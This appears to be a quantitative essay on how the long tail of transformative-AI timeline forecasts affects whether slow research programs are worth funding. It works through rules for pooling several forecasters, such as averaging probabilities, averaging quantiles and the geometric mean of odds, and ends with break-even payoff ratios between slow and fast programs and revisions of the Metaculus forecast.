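| Years without AI | Probability of late scenario | Late peak at year 30 | Late peak at year 15 | One-peaked lognormal |
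|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 24% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 31% | Almost 0% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 42% | Almost 0% | 19% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 50% | Almost 0% | 28% |

If AI hasn't arrived by year 4, the late scenario becomes more likely by the same amount in both two-peaked forecasts, but this helps the program in only one of them. With a peak at year 15, a program that starts at year 4 has even less chance of success than one that starts now. Anyone planning to wait and see therefore needs evidence of how long the delay will last as well as evidence that there is one. A slow program would benefit much more from a slowdown in chip production that will take decades to reverse than from a temporary shortage of electricity.

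Several forecasters expect the most informative period for AI timelines to come soon. 80,000 Hours expects to find out between 2028 and 2032 whether AI can overcome its bottlenecks. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs.

### Starting now, later or on a small scale

With the late peak at year 30, waiting four years to start a program lowers its chance of finishing before AI arrives by about three percentage points, from 24% to 21%. A program that starts in four years has a 42% chance of finishing first if AI has not arrived by then, but there is only a 50% chance that AI will take more than four years. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the 21%, which is S(24).

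In return, the funder avoids paying for the program if AI arrives first. Suppose success is worth 100 units and the program costs 10, all payable at the start. A third option is to spend 1 unit on a small team now and the other 9 in four years if AI hasn't arrived by then.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in full now | 23.8 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Wait four years, then decide | 21.0 | 5 | 16.0 |
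| Start small, then decide | 23.8 | 5.5 | 18.3 |

The small start does best because it keeps the program on schedule while putting off most of the spending. It works only if a small team can do the first four years of work at full speed, which is most plausible for the kind of serial research Soares describes. A program that needs expensive equipment or a large staff from the beginning would fall behind.

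The advantage of waiting also depends on when the funder pays. If the funder spreads the 10 units evenly over twenty years and stops paying when AI arrives, waiting four years saves only about 1 unit on average and gives up 2.8 units of expected payoff, so the program should start now. Most research costs are salaries, which are closer to this case than to a single payment at the start.

With the late peak at year 15, the expected payoff of starting now is less than a fifth of a unit, and none of the three plans is worth its cost. A funder who can't tell which forecast is right might consider them equally likely. The expected payoffs are then half those in the table, and the net values are about 2 units for starting in full, 5.5 for waiting and 6.5 for starting small.

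Individual researchers may not be able to start small, because learning a difficult field can take years. Wiblin reports that Ord advises people to specialise while governments and the safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe. Benson-Tilsen's essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* also recommends work for worlds where AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, alongside work for the next ten years. Under a two-peaked forecast, a few researchers can begin the slow work now so that it can be expanded later, and a funder can review whether to expand it as the near scenario either happens or becomes less likely.

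## Individual forecasts and pooled forecasts

The Metaculus forecast behind the running example combines the answers of about 1,900 people. Its long tail might reflect what most of them believe or come from a few who expect a very long wait. The tail also depends on the *pooling rule*, the formula that combines the forecasts into one. Common rules can produce almost identical medians but estimates for a twenty-year program that differ nearly fivefold.

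### Four rules and three forecasters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each think that the yearly chance of AI arriving stays constant, and their medians are 2, 5 and 20 years. Each person's survival curve, the probability that AI has not arrived by year t, is then S(t) = 2^(−t/m), where m is their median. At year 20, this probability is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, for Ana; 2^(−4), or 6.25%, for Ben; and 2^(−1), or 50%, for Carla.

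*Averaging probabilities*, also known as the linear pool, takes the mean of the three curves at each date:

S(20) = (0.1% + 6.25% + 50%) / 3 = 18.8%.

*Averaging quantiles* takes the mean of the dates at which the forecasters reach the same probability. A forecaster with median m reaches a survival probability of s after m × log₂(1/s) years. The mean of the three dates is 9 × log₂(1/s), because 2, 5 and 20 average 9. The pooled forecast is therefore another exponential, with a median of nine years:

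S(20) = 2^(−20/9) = 21.4%.

*Taking the median forecaster* means using the middle probability at each date. Ben's curve always lies between the other two, so S(20) is 6.25%.

*The geometric mean of odds* starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). At year 20 the odds that AI has not arrived are 1/1023 for Ana, 1/15 for Ben and 1 for Carla. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

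(1/1023 × 1/15 × 1)^(1/3) = 1/24.85,

and turning these odds back into a probability gives S(20) = 1/25.85, or 3.9%.

| Rule | Median | S(5) | S(10) | S(20) | S(40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 5.1 years | 51% | 33% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| Averaging quantiles | 9.0 years | 68% | 46% | 21.4% | 4.6% |
| Median forecaster | 5.0 years | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.1 years | 51% | 23% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

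Three of the rules give a median of about five years but differ by a factor of about 80 at year 40, so the median alone doesn't distinguish them.

Averaging quantiles gives the highest figure at year 20, but from about year 24 it gives a lower figure than averaging probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two pools always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. Here both have a mean arrival time of 13 years, but the standard deviation is 13 years for the quantile average and 21 for the probability average. The narrower forecast is still more favourable to a twenty-year program because the wider forecast's longer tail makes a difference only in later years.

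### Averaging probabilities also averages the values

Averaging probabilities has a property that makes it convenient for valuing research. The value it gives a program is exactly the average of the values the individual forecasters would give. To see why, let w_i be the weight on forecaster i, with the weights adding up to 1, and let V_i be the program's value under that forecaster's curve S_i. Putting the pooled curve into the basic formula gives

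V = v × ∫ f_R(r) [Σ w_i S_i(r)] dr
 = Σ w_i × [v × ∫ f_R(r) S_i(r) dr]
 = Σ w_i V_i.

The second line only changes the order of addition. This is valid because the basic formula is linear in S, as are the versions that subtract the probability of "never" or keep part of the payoff after AI arrives.

If the twenty-year program is worth 100 units when finished in time, Ana values it at 0.1 units, Ben at 6.25 and Carla at 50. The average of these values is 18.8 units, which is also the program's value under the averaged curve. The other rules give 21.4, 6.3 and 3.9 units, so none of them matches the average of the individual values.

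The identity assumes the forecasters agree about everything except when AI will arrive. Suppose Carla thinks success would be worth 200 units, while Ana and Ben think it would be worth 50. The average payoff is still 100 units, and multiplying it by the pooled 18.8% gives 18.8 units. But the average of their three valuations is 34.4 units, because Carla expects both the longest wait and the largest payoff. When people also disagree about the payoff or the maturation time, a planner should calculate a value for each person and average those values.

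### One forecaster can carry the tail

As t grows, the shorter forecasts approach zero and leave only the longest one. With n equally weighted people, the averaged curve therefore approaches

S(t) ≈ S_longest(t) / n.

Carla's forecast, divided by three, contributes 16.7 percentage points of the pooled 18.8% at year 20 and 8.3 points of the pooled 8.5% at year 40. If she left the panel, the pooled forecast at year 20 would fall to 3.2%, the average of the other two, and the program would lose five-sixths of its value.

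A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve this. If nine people share Ana's forecast and one shares Carla's, the average at year 20 is 5.1%, and 98% of that comes from the person who shares Carla's forecast.

The running example could have a tail of this kind. Suppose three forecasters each assume a constant yearly chance of the event, with medians of 1.7, 4.3 and 11 years. Their average chance that it has not yet happened is 74.6% at 1.5 years, 49.9% at four years and 25.0% at ten, which matches the published quartiles almost exactly. At year 20 the average is 10.8%, close to the 12% from the fitted lognormal. But the individual figures at year 20 are 0.03%, 4% and 28%, and without the last forecaster the average is only 2%. We can't tell from the pooled numbers whether the forecasters are individually uncertain or fairly confident but in disagreement.

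The average can also have a fat tail when none of the individual forecasts does. Ana's survival probability halves every two years, Ben's every five and Carla's every twenty. The average of the three takes about 5 years to halve the first time, then about 9, 15 and 19 years for the next three halvings. It slows down for the same reason that uncertainty about the hazard gives one person's forecast a fat tail.

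Pooling the forecasts of confident people who disagree can also create two peaks. Suppose one person's forecast is a bell curve centred on year 3 with a standard deviation of one year, and another's is centred on year 25 with a standard deviation of four years. Averaging the probabilities gives two peaks with very little probability between years 6 and 15. The pooled S(20) is 45%, which is far from both people's estimates, since the first puts it at almost zero and the second at 89%.

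Averaging the quantiles of those two forecasts gives a single bell curve centred on year 14, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. S(20) falls to 0.8%, and the most likely date becomes one that both people consider very unlikely. Cooke (2022) explains the mathematics in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. The width of a quantile average depends only on how uncertain each expert is, so it stays the same however far apart their forecasts are.

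The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness to the average, because a single very small probability can dominate it. If one forecaster puts S(20) at exactly zero, the pooled figure is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

The choice of pooling method affects real forecasts, such as the three that the AI Futures Project made in August of when an automated coder will arrive. Lognormal curves through each person's median and 90% date give a wait of more than twenty years a probability of about 0.05% for Kokotajlo, 12% for Halstead and 19% for Lifland. Averaging these probabilities gives 10%, averaging quantiles or taking the median forecaster gives 12%, and taking the geometric mean of odds gives 2.4%.

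That 2.4% depends heavily on a number Kokotajlo never stated. If we fit a Weibull curve to his two dates and leave the other two forecasts unchanged, the geometric mean drops to 0.2%. If we fit a log-logistic curve instead, it rises to 4.5%. The average of the probabilities stays at about 10% in each case. A planner who prefers the geometric rule should therefore ask each forecaster directly about year 20, because the choice of curve for extrapolating a thin tail can change the answer more than twentyfold.

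### Which rule has the better record

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the proposed pooling rules and reviews the theory behind them. Researchers have since tested many of these rules, and none performs best in every case.

The main theoretical objection to averaging probabilities comes from Ranjan and Gneiting (2010). *Combining probability forecasts* shows that if well-calibrated forecasters give different probabilities, any weighted average of them is badly calibrated and too vague. Roughly, this is because each forecaster may have separate evidence, which an average doesn't combine. If two people each reach 70% for independent reasons, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%, but the average stays at 70%.

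Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the argument to whole distributions. If every forecast has the right centre but too wide a spread, no weighted average of them will be narrow enough.

Ranjan and Gneiting correct for this by passing the averaged probability through a beta distribution, which can move it closer to 0 or 1. If both parameters are set to 2, an average of x becomes 3x² − 2x³. In the three-forecaster example, this would cut S(20) from 18.8% to 9.3%. The parameters have to be estimated from past forecasts with known outcomes, so the value of 2 is only an illustration for a twenty-year AI forecast. The correction also makes more sense when forecasters have separate evidence than when they interpret the same evidence differently, as often seems to happen in public debate about AI timelines.

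The evidence on averaging quantiles is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested it on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and it did better than averaging probabilities both when the probability average was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

Cooke found the reverse in 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts estimated quantities in their own fields. The true values of 580 of these quantities were known, and Cooke tested whether they fell inside the experts' stated ranges about as often as they should.

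| Method | Studies where the test rejected it at the 5% level | At the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities equally | 2 of 49 | 1 of 49 |
| Weighting experts by past performance | 3 of 49 | 1 of 49 |
| Averaging quantiles | 28 of 49 | 15 of 49 |

The average study had only about 12 questions with known answers, so passing the test doesn't prove good calibration. But 28 failures are hard to dismiss, and averaging quantiles failed because its ranges were too narrow.

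The two results may be compatible. Economists forecasting next year's inflation use much the same data and tend to give similar answers, so ignoring their differences makes little difference to the result. The experts in Cooke's studies could be much further apart. Forecasters' median AI timelines range from a few years to several decades, which is a reason to give Cooke's result more weight here.

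The geometric mean of odds has done well on yes/no questions. In a test with 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, it beat both the median and the average of probabilities. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts given more weight, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. With equal weights, all three rules scored between 0.130 and 0.138, so discounting old forecasts helped more than changing the rule.

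Supporters of the geometric rule also argue that averaging discards the information in extreme forecasts. If an outsider says 10% and an insider with private information says 0.1%, the average is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the insider says 0.01%. The geometric rule gives 1.0% and 0.3%, respectively. This sensitivity could be useful if employees of AI companies know something that outsiders don't. It is less useful if the tiny probability comes only from extending a curve fitted to nearer dates.

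*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities directly. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric rule gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is the correct probability. How well this fits AI timelines depends on why people disagree. Someone who thinks current methods will soon be enough and someone who thinks a major idea is missing can't both be right, so treating their forecasts as rival hypotheses seems reasonable.

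### Pooling before or after new evidence

Another argument for geometric pooling is that it is *externally Bayesian*. If forecasters agree about how strongly a piece of evidence supports each possible arrival date, they get the same pooled forecast whether they update before or after pooling. Averaging probabilities lacks this property, which matters to anyone who updates a pooled forecast as the years pass.

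Suppose four years pass without transformative AI. With constant yearly chances, Ana, Ben and Carla each give the same probability for the next twenty years as they did at the start, so averaging their new answers gives 18.8% again. But a planner who had pooled them at the start and then updated the pooled curve would get

S(24) / S(4) = 15.7% / 56.5% = 27.8%.

The difference comes from the weights. Ana gave AI only a 25% chance of taking more than four years, while Carla gave it 87%. After four years without AI, Bayes' rule lowers Ana's weight from 33% to 15% and raises Carla's to 51%. Averaging the new answers with equal weights ignores this evidence about whose forecast was right. A planner who treats the forecasters as rival hypotheses should use the updated weights.

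Geometric pooling avoids the inconsistency if it uses each person's whole distribution. Multiplying the three probability densities, taking the cube root and rescaling the result to total 100% gives an exponential whose hazard is the average of the three hazards. Its median is four years, so it is the constant curve from the first section, and S(20) is 3.1% both before and after the wait. The drawback of this consistency is that the rule never gives more weight to whoever predicted the wait better.

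The geometric rule's result also depends on how the question is phrased. The rule gives 3.1% when applied to whole distributions and 3.9% when applied to the yes/no question about year 20. Averaging gives 18.8% either way.

### Whether any of this tests a twenty-year tail

None of the evidence comes from forecasts about an event decades away. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in subject. It compares rules for combining forecasts of when something will happen. Its real-world test uses the date of the first hard freeze of the season at 103 places in Norway and neighbouring parts of Fennoscandia. The longest forecast covered 122 days, and twenty years is about sixty times as long. Weather forecasters can also estimate the best weights from past seasons, because a first freeze happens every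 year, whereas there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to estimate weights from.

*Hazard blending*, one of the methods that Cunen and colleagues tested, could still be useful. It pools the forecasts' hazards, which are the chances of the event happening at each moment if it hasn't happened yet. A forecast that ends early contributes until it ends, and the remaining forecasts determine the pooled hazard after that.

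This method suits AI forecasts that stop after a few years. Suppose one forecast gives S(10) = 10% and has no figures for later years. Carla's gives S(10) = 71% and S(20) = 50%, so if AI has already taken ten years, it has a 71% chance of taking at least ten more. With equal weights, the blended S(10) is 40%, and S(20) is 0.40 × 0.71, or about 29%. The method assumes that the first forecaster would accept Carla's hazard after year 10, which a planner should check with that forecaster if possible.

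Planners can use the tests to find general faults, such as the narrowness of quantile averages when experts disagree, but not to decide whether 19% or 4% is the better pooled estimate for year 20. Scores on ordinary questions also provide little evidence about the accuracy of very small probabilities. Changing a forecast from 4% to 2% barely affects its Brier score but halves the estimated value of a slow program.

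### How Metaculus and the Grace survey combine answers

Metaculus pools each person's latest forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and weights number n in proportion to e^(√n). If all of the roughly 1,900 forecasts for the first general AI system still counted, the 60 most recent would have about half the total weight. The tail of the pooled forecast could therefore change noticeably if a few dozen people updated their forecasts and everyone else did not.

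The site's FAQ describes its community prediction as a recency-weighted median but doesn't explain how this works for date questions, where each person enters a whole distribution. The pooling method would matter a great deal for slow programs. With Ana, Ben and Carla, a median at each date would give 6% at year 20, while an average would give 19%. If most forecasters expect AI well before year 20 and a minority expect a long wait, the length of that wait has little effect on the median.

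Researchers who have the individual forecasts can choose how to pool them. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) took an equally weighted average of the probability densities that Metaculus users gave for numbers such as total cases in Europe, one to three weeks ahead. A planner with the individual AI forecasts could do the same, and could also see how many people account for the tail and whether any second peak came from disagreement between forecasters. A single forecaster can also produce two peaks, because Metaculus lets each person combine up to five curves.

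*Forecasting AI Progress* explains that the 2016 survey led by Katja Grace took the mean of the respondents' cumulative probabilities at each year. The averaging identity therefore applies, and the value of a slow program under the pooled curve is the average of its values under the respondents' fitted curves. One respondent in a group of 300 can add at most a third of a percentage point to S(20).

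*Forecasting AI Progress* pooled the answers to its own 2019 survey differently. It fitted a gamma distribution to each of 289 people's answers, then took the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters. The two medians can come from different people, so the pooled curve may not match anyone's forecast. The survey team chose this method partly because some earlier research had found it more accurate and partly because it is less sensitive to outliers. For Ana, Ben and Carla, this method would give Ben's forecast and an S(20) of 6%.

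The team also tried averaging the probabilities. The two methods gave very similar years for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but the median-parameters curve was steeper. The paper suggests that this is partly because gamma curves assume AI will eventually arrive, and it advises caution about the far tail. However, the team also fitted gamma curves before averaging, so that assumption can't fully explain the difference. Taking medians probably removed some of the disagreement that makes an averaged curve spread out.

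### Whether to pool at all

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that lasting disagreement among experts should make everyone's forecast broad. Anyone who chooses one narrow forecast assigns very little probability to equally well-informed people seeing things more clearly, which he says "actually happens half the time". The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. Ord says one "could do a lot worse" than simply mixing Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 forecasts for the automation of remote work.

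Ord gives Erdil's more recent median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, which leaves about half of Erdil's probability after that year. An equal average of the three forecasts therefore puts at least a sixth of its probability after 2045, even if the other two forecasters are certain that AI will come sooner. A slow program due to finish in 2045 would keep at least a sixth of its value.

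Ord points out that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier. These shifts are weak evidence that each had been partly right, but Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier again.

Different definitions of AGI don't explain all the disagreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people who have similar training, work in the same organisations, and use the same data and definition often reach very different conclusions. Structured disagreement matters more than consensus, according to the same review. Decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values, and a pooled curve doesn't show this.

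It may therefore be better to weight explanations rather than people. If Ana and Carla disagree mainly about whether AI can automate its own research, a planner can estimate the probability that it can, then use that probability to average the forecasts that follow from each answer. This is still an ordinary mixture, but the planner can update the weights as evidence comes in. If new results showed that Carla's main obstacle had disappeared, it would make little sense to give her forecast a third of the weight just because she was one of three people on the panel.

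With equal weights, the pooled forecast also depends on who is chosen for the panel. Adding another person with Ana's forecast lowers S(20) from 18.8% to 14.1%, and adding another with Carla's raises it to 26.6%, even if the newcomers have no evidence of their own. Experts read and influence one another, so several similar forecasts may represent only one independent opinion. Some people publish forecasts that already take other experts' views into account, and pooling these counts some opinions twice.

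These are good reasons to use unequal weights, but the evidence for trusting one person completely is poor. In Cooke's 49 studies, the calibration test rejected about three-quarters of the individual experts at the 5% level. Weighting experts by their performance gave the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 40 studies, although this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and judge the result.

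Selecting the best forecasters also has a mixed record. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the whole Metaculus crowd with groups of 5 to 30 top past performers. On yes/no questions, groups with only a few members almost always did worse than the whole crowd.

Even someone with strong reasons to trust Ana should leave some room for Carla. A planner who gives Ana's forecast a weight of 90% and Carla's 10% gets

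S(20) = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%,

which is about fifty times Ana's own figure. To keep the program's value within twice what Ana would estimate, the planner would have to give Carla less than about a 1 in 500 chance of being right. Few arguments about the future of AI justify that much confidence.

The adjustment is much smaller for forecasters who have already allowed for being wrong. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast put S(20) at 10–14%, and giving Carla's forecast a 10% weight would raise it only to 14–18%.

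## Comparing slow and fast programs when the tail is uncertain

A slow program with a 12% chance of finishing in time may still be worth starting, because fast programs can also finish too late and a slow one may be worth much more if it succeeds. A planner therefore has to compare the two.

### The break-even payoff ratio

Suppose a fast program takes d years and is worth v_f if it finishes before transformative AI, while a slow one takes D years and is worth v_s. Their expected values are v_f × S(d) and v_s × S(D), which are equal when

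v_s / v_f = S(d) / S(D).

This is the *break-even payoff ratio*, which is how many times more valuable the slow program must be, if finished in time, to match the fast one. The table compares a twenty-year program with a two-year one, giving the ratio under the curves from the earlier sections.

| Forecast | S(2) | S(20) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, median only | 71% | 3.1% | 23 |
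| Weibull | 66% | 9.6% | 7 |
| Lognormal | 70% | 11.8% | 6 |
| Log-logistic | 70% | 12.7% | 5.5 |
| Two peaks, late one at year 30 | 70% | 24% | 3 |
| Two peaks, late one at year 15 | 70% | 0.16% | About 450 |

The forecasts differ little for year 2, so nearly all the variation comes from year 20. The exponential's 23 is too high for the running example because that curve does not match the upper quartile.

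The payoffs v_f and v_s have to include the chance that the research works. Under the lognormal, v_s must be about six times v_f. If the fast program has a 50% chance of producing a usable method and the slow one has a 10% chance, the slow method must therefore be worth about 30 times as much as the fast one. Doubling the slow program's cost also doubles the payoff it needs.

An uncertain finishing date helps the slow program. If both programs have lognormal finishing times with σ_R = 1, the fast one has a 66% chance of finishing before AI arrives and the slow one has a 17% chance. The slow program then has to be worth about 4 times as much as the fast one to match its expected value, down from 6 times. The ratio is also much smaller for programs of similar length: under the lognormal, a twenty-year program has to be worth only about twice as much as a ten-year one.

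### When the ranking doesn't depend on the shape

In the running example, the quartiles imply that S(2) is between 50% and 75% and S(20) is at most 25%. The break-even ratio is therefore at least 0.50/0.25 = 2, so a slow program worth less than twice as much as the fast one has the lower expected value under every curve that fits those quartiles.

The ratio 0.75/S(20) has no upper limit unless the planner makes a further assumption. If the yearly chance of AI arriving never rises after the median, S(20) is at least 7.9%, so the ratio is at most 0.75/0.079 = 9.5. A slow program worth ten times as much as the fast one then has the higher expected value whichever curve is right. Only a forecast in which the yearly chance rises after the median, such as the one with a late peak at year 15, can reverse that ranking.

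If the slow program's payoff is between 2 and 9.5 times the fast program's, their ranking depends on the shape of the forecast's tail, so a planner should spend time estimating it. Outside that range, more work on the forecast is unlikely to change the decision.

The choice of forecaster can matter more than the choice of curve. A lognormal fitted to Toby Ord's median and 90% date gives an S(20) of about 38% and a break-even ratio of about 2.3. The expert panel's forecast gives a ratio of at most 1.7, even if its whole 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100 is counted as a chance that AGI never arrives. A slow program worth three times as much as a fast one would be the better choice under both of these forecasts, but not under the lognormal fitted to the running example.

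### Averages, ranges and worst cases

Suppose the fast program is worth 100 units if finished in time and the slow one 1,000.

| Forecast | Fast program | Slow program | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 66 | 96 | Slow, by 30 |
| Lognormal | 70 | 118 | Slow, by 48 |
| Two peaks, late one at year 30 | 70 | 238 | Slow, by 168 |
| Two peaks, late one at year 15 | 70 | 2 | Fast, by 68 |

A planner who gives the four forecasts equal weight values the slow program at 113 units and the fast one at 69. To prefer the fast program, the planner would have to put more than half the weight on the late peak at year 15. Few people could justify that much weight, because they would need to know roughly when a long delay would end.

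Combining the forecasts requires averaging the values, not the break-even ratios. If the two-peaked forecasts are equally likely, the average S(20) is 12% and the break-even ratio is about 6. Averaging the ratios of 3 and 450 gives about 226, which isn't a sensible threshold for choosing between the programs.

A cautious planner might instead choose the program with the best worst case. The slow program's worst case is 2 units and the fast one's is 66, so the fast program ranks first. But this result depends on one forecast. Without it, the slow program's worst case is 96 units and the slow program ranks first. If the planner allows every curve that fits the quartiles, S(20) could be zero, and no payoff would be large enough for the slow program to rank first.

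*Minimax regret*, a less extreme cautious rule, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. That shortfall could reach 68 units for the slow program and 168 for the fast one, so the rule picks the slow program. With only two options, it always gives the same answer as putting equal weight on the forecast that most favours the slow program and the one that most favours the fast program.

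Another approach is to keep the whole range and act only when an option looks good throughout it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argues against this rule in general because he thinks it would lead to worse results on average than acting on one's best estimates. He also says an honest range of plausible probabilities often runs almost from 0 to 1, so the rule would exclude nearly every action. People avoid this by ignoring the more speculative considerations, a fix he considers ad hoc. He prefers to build model uncertainty and possible downsides into the estimate itself.

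The example supports him, because neither program is better under all four forecasts and so the interval rule can't rank them. Caution is also less useful here than for a risky action, because the main downside of a slow program is that its money and staff could have done something else. Still, the weights behind an average are rough, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell how much it depends on them. It seems best to use the average to decide and publish the range beside it.

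A funder can split its budget between the two programs. Suppose each program's payoff grows with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money doubles the payoff. The best split then gives each program a share proportional to the square of its expected value at equal funding. Under the lognormal, a slow program whose success would be worth three times as much as the fast one's has half the fast program's expected value, but it still gets about a fifth of the budget.

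### How news about the next two years affects year 20

AI forecasts change often, and most of the news concerns the near future. In the lognormal version of the running example, AI has about a 30% chance of arriving within two years. Suppose news raises that chance to 60%, so that S(2) falls from 69.5% to 40%. The effect on S(20) depends on which later dates lose the probability.

If all the extra probability comes from years 2 to 20, S(20) stays at 11.8%. Those years held 58 percentage points, more than the 30 that moved.

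If every date after year 2 loses the same share of its probability, S(20) falls in proportion to S(2):

11.8% × 40/69.5 = 6.8%.

If the news means that everything will happen faster, it compresses the whole curve. Survival probability fell to 40% after 5.64 years on the old curve and does so after two years on the new one, so the new curve reaches each probability in 2/5.64 = 0.354 times the original time. The survival probability at year 20 is now 2.6%, which the old curve reached at year 20 × 5.64/2 = 56.4.

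| Where the probability comes from | S(20) | 90% date | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 11.8% | 23 years | 6 |
| Years 2 to 20 only | 11.8% | 23 years | 3.4 |
| All later dates in proportion | 6.8% | 14 years | 6 |
| Whole curve compressed | 2.6% | 8 years | 16 |

As the last column shows, news that AI is closer doesn't always favor the fast program, because it also makes the two-year program more likely to finish too late. If the probability added to early dates comes from the middle of the forecast, the slow program becomes more attractive relative to the fast one. If the probabilities of all later dates shrink in proportion, the comparison doesn't change. The slow program becomes less attractive relative to the fast one only if the probability of very late arrival shrinks by an especially large proportion.

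Bayes' rule gives a way to check which case applies:

new S(20) = old S(20) × P(news | AI takes over 20 years) / P(news).

The fraction is 1 if the news is as likely in worlds where AI takes more than twenty years as it is overall. It is 0.58 in the proportional case and 0.22 in the compressed one. A planner can therefore ask a forecaster how surprising the news would be if AI were still more than twenty years away.

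### Which pattern fits November 2026

The AI Futures Project's November revision doesn't include late dates, so we can't tell from its published figures which pattern its forecasters had in mind. Their methods suggest something close to compression. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research. Few futures in which AI takes decades would show such a large speed-up now, so this filter probably removes a larger share of late dates than of early ones.

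Brendan Halstead's August forecast had another feature that works in the same direction. He thought the model overlooked ways AI could speed up the development and production of hardware. To allow for this, he limited the time between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, according to Lifland and colleagues. In each simulation, the limit was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or infinite. In a forecast with this structure, early progress in coding removes most of the tail. For example, if the automated coder arrives in 2027, expert-dominating AI can arrive after 2046 only in the quarter of simulations with no limit.

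Tadepalli's objection to the forecast supports nearly the opposite conclusion. If METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research, then for someone who already expected a later ceiling, the near scenario arrives sooner and the probability of the late scenario doesn't change. This is the case where S(20) stays the same. Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as evidence against AI assistance being decisive, since it is hard to see how DeepMind caught up if better internal models gave their owners a lasting advantage.

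Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position in between. He makes a strong update towards AI research being automated soon, but only a moderate one towards this setting off an accelerating run to superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into stages:

- Better AI supplies more research labour. This link now looks much stronger to him.
- More labour increases the total research effort, unless computing power for experiments holds it back. He makes only a minor update here.
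- More effort produces better AI. He thinks this link is a bit stronger than he had believed.

METR's findings are evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps. They are not a test of the more moderate view that Davidson finds plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A forecaster whose probability of late timelines rested on the extreme view should cut S(20) sharply, but one who held the moderate view should cut it much less.

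Some people with longer timelines have shortened them. According to Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that language models lacked fundamental abilities, now expects superintelligence by 2030. This is evidence against assuming that people who hold that view will ignore new developments. However, we can't tell from a single date how much probability Patel leaves for the 2040s.

Proportional shrinkage seems a reasonable middle estimate for a planner who accepts METR's report but gives some weight to a later ceiling. In the example, it makes S(20) about 7%, close to the average of the three cases.

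Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments might respond to the same news by limiting or pausing AI development. Suppose the compressed curve is right but there is a 5% chance of a twenty-year halt that begins before transformative AI arrives. S(20) is then 0.95 × 2.6% + 5%, or about 7.5%. A small change in the chance of a long halt can offset most of the drop in S(20) from the technical news.

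### How the Metaculus forecast has moved

The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is a real example of repeated revision. In December 2024, its median was January 2032, with lower and upper quartiles of July 2027 and April 2043. By February 2025 the median had moved earlier, to April 2030, but by October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. The next table gives these dates as years from each forecast, along with a lognormal fitted to the median and upper quartile.

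| Forecast | Years to the quartiles | S(20) | Break-even ratio, 2 against 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.6, 7.0 and 18 | 23% | 3.5 |
| February 2025 | 1.7, 5.1 and 13 | 17% | 4.5 |
| October 2025 | 3.0, 7.6 and 20 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Running example, 2026 | 1.5, 4 and 10 | 12% | 6 |

The upper quartile stayed about 2.5 times as far away as the median throughout, and the forecast stretched and shrank almost as a whole. Between October 2025 and autumn 2026, all three waiting times roughly halved, which is the compressed pattern. This might reflect a considered view about late dates, or people might just find it easier to shift a whole curve than to decide which years should lose probability.

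The estimated value of a twenty-year program rose by about half over eight months of 2025, then halved in about a year. Anyone who cancelled a slow program in February 2025 because of the new forecast might have wanted to restart it by October.

The shift is larger over a longer period. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. 80,000 Hours, which made the graph, gives the period as four years. The passing of time explains only four or five years of that 45-year drop, and the rest came from people changing their minds.

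If the forecast had the same lognormal shape at the start and end of the period, S(20) fell from 75% to 15%, and the break-even ratio for a two-year and a twenty-year program rose from 1.3 to about 5. In 2020, a planner could have favoured the twenty-year program even if its payoff was only a third larger than the two-year program's.

A forecaster who expects to lower S(20) next year should lower it now, so the past decline shouldn't simply be extended into the future. Todd's finding that most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress supports lowering the estimate now, but S(20) rose in 2025, so later revisions may not all be downward.

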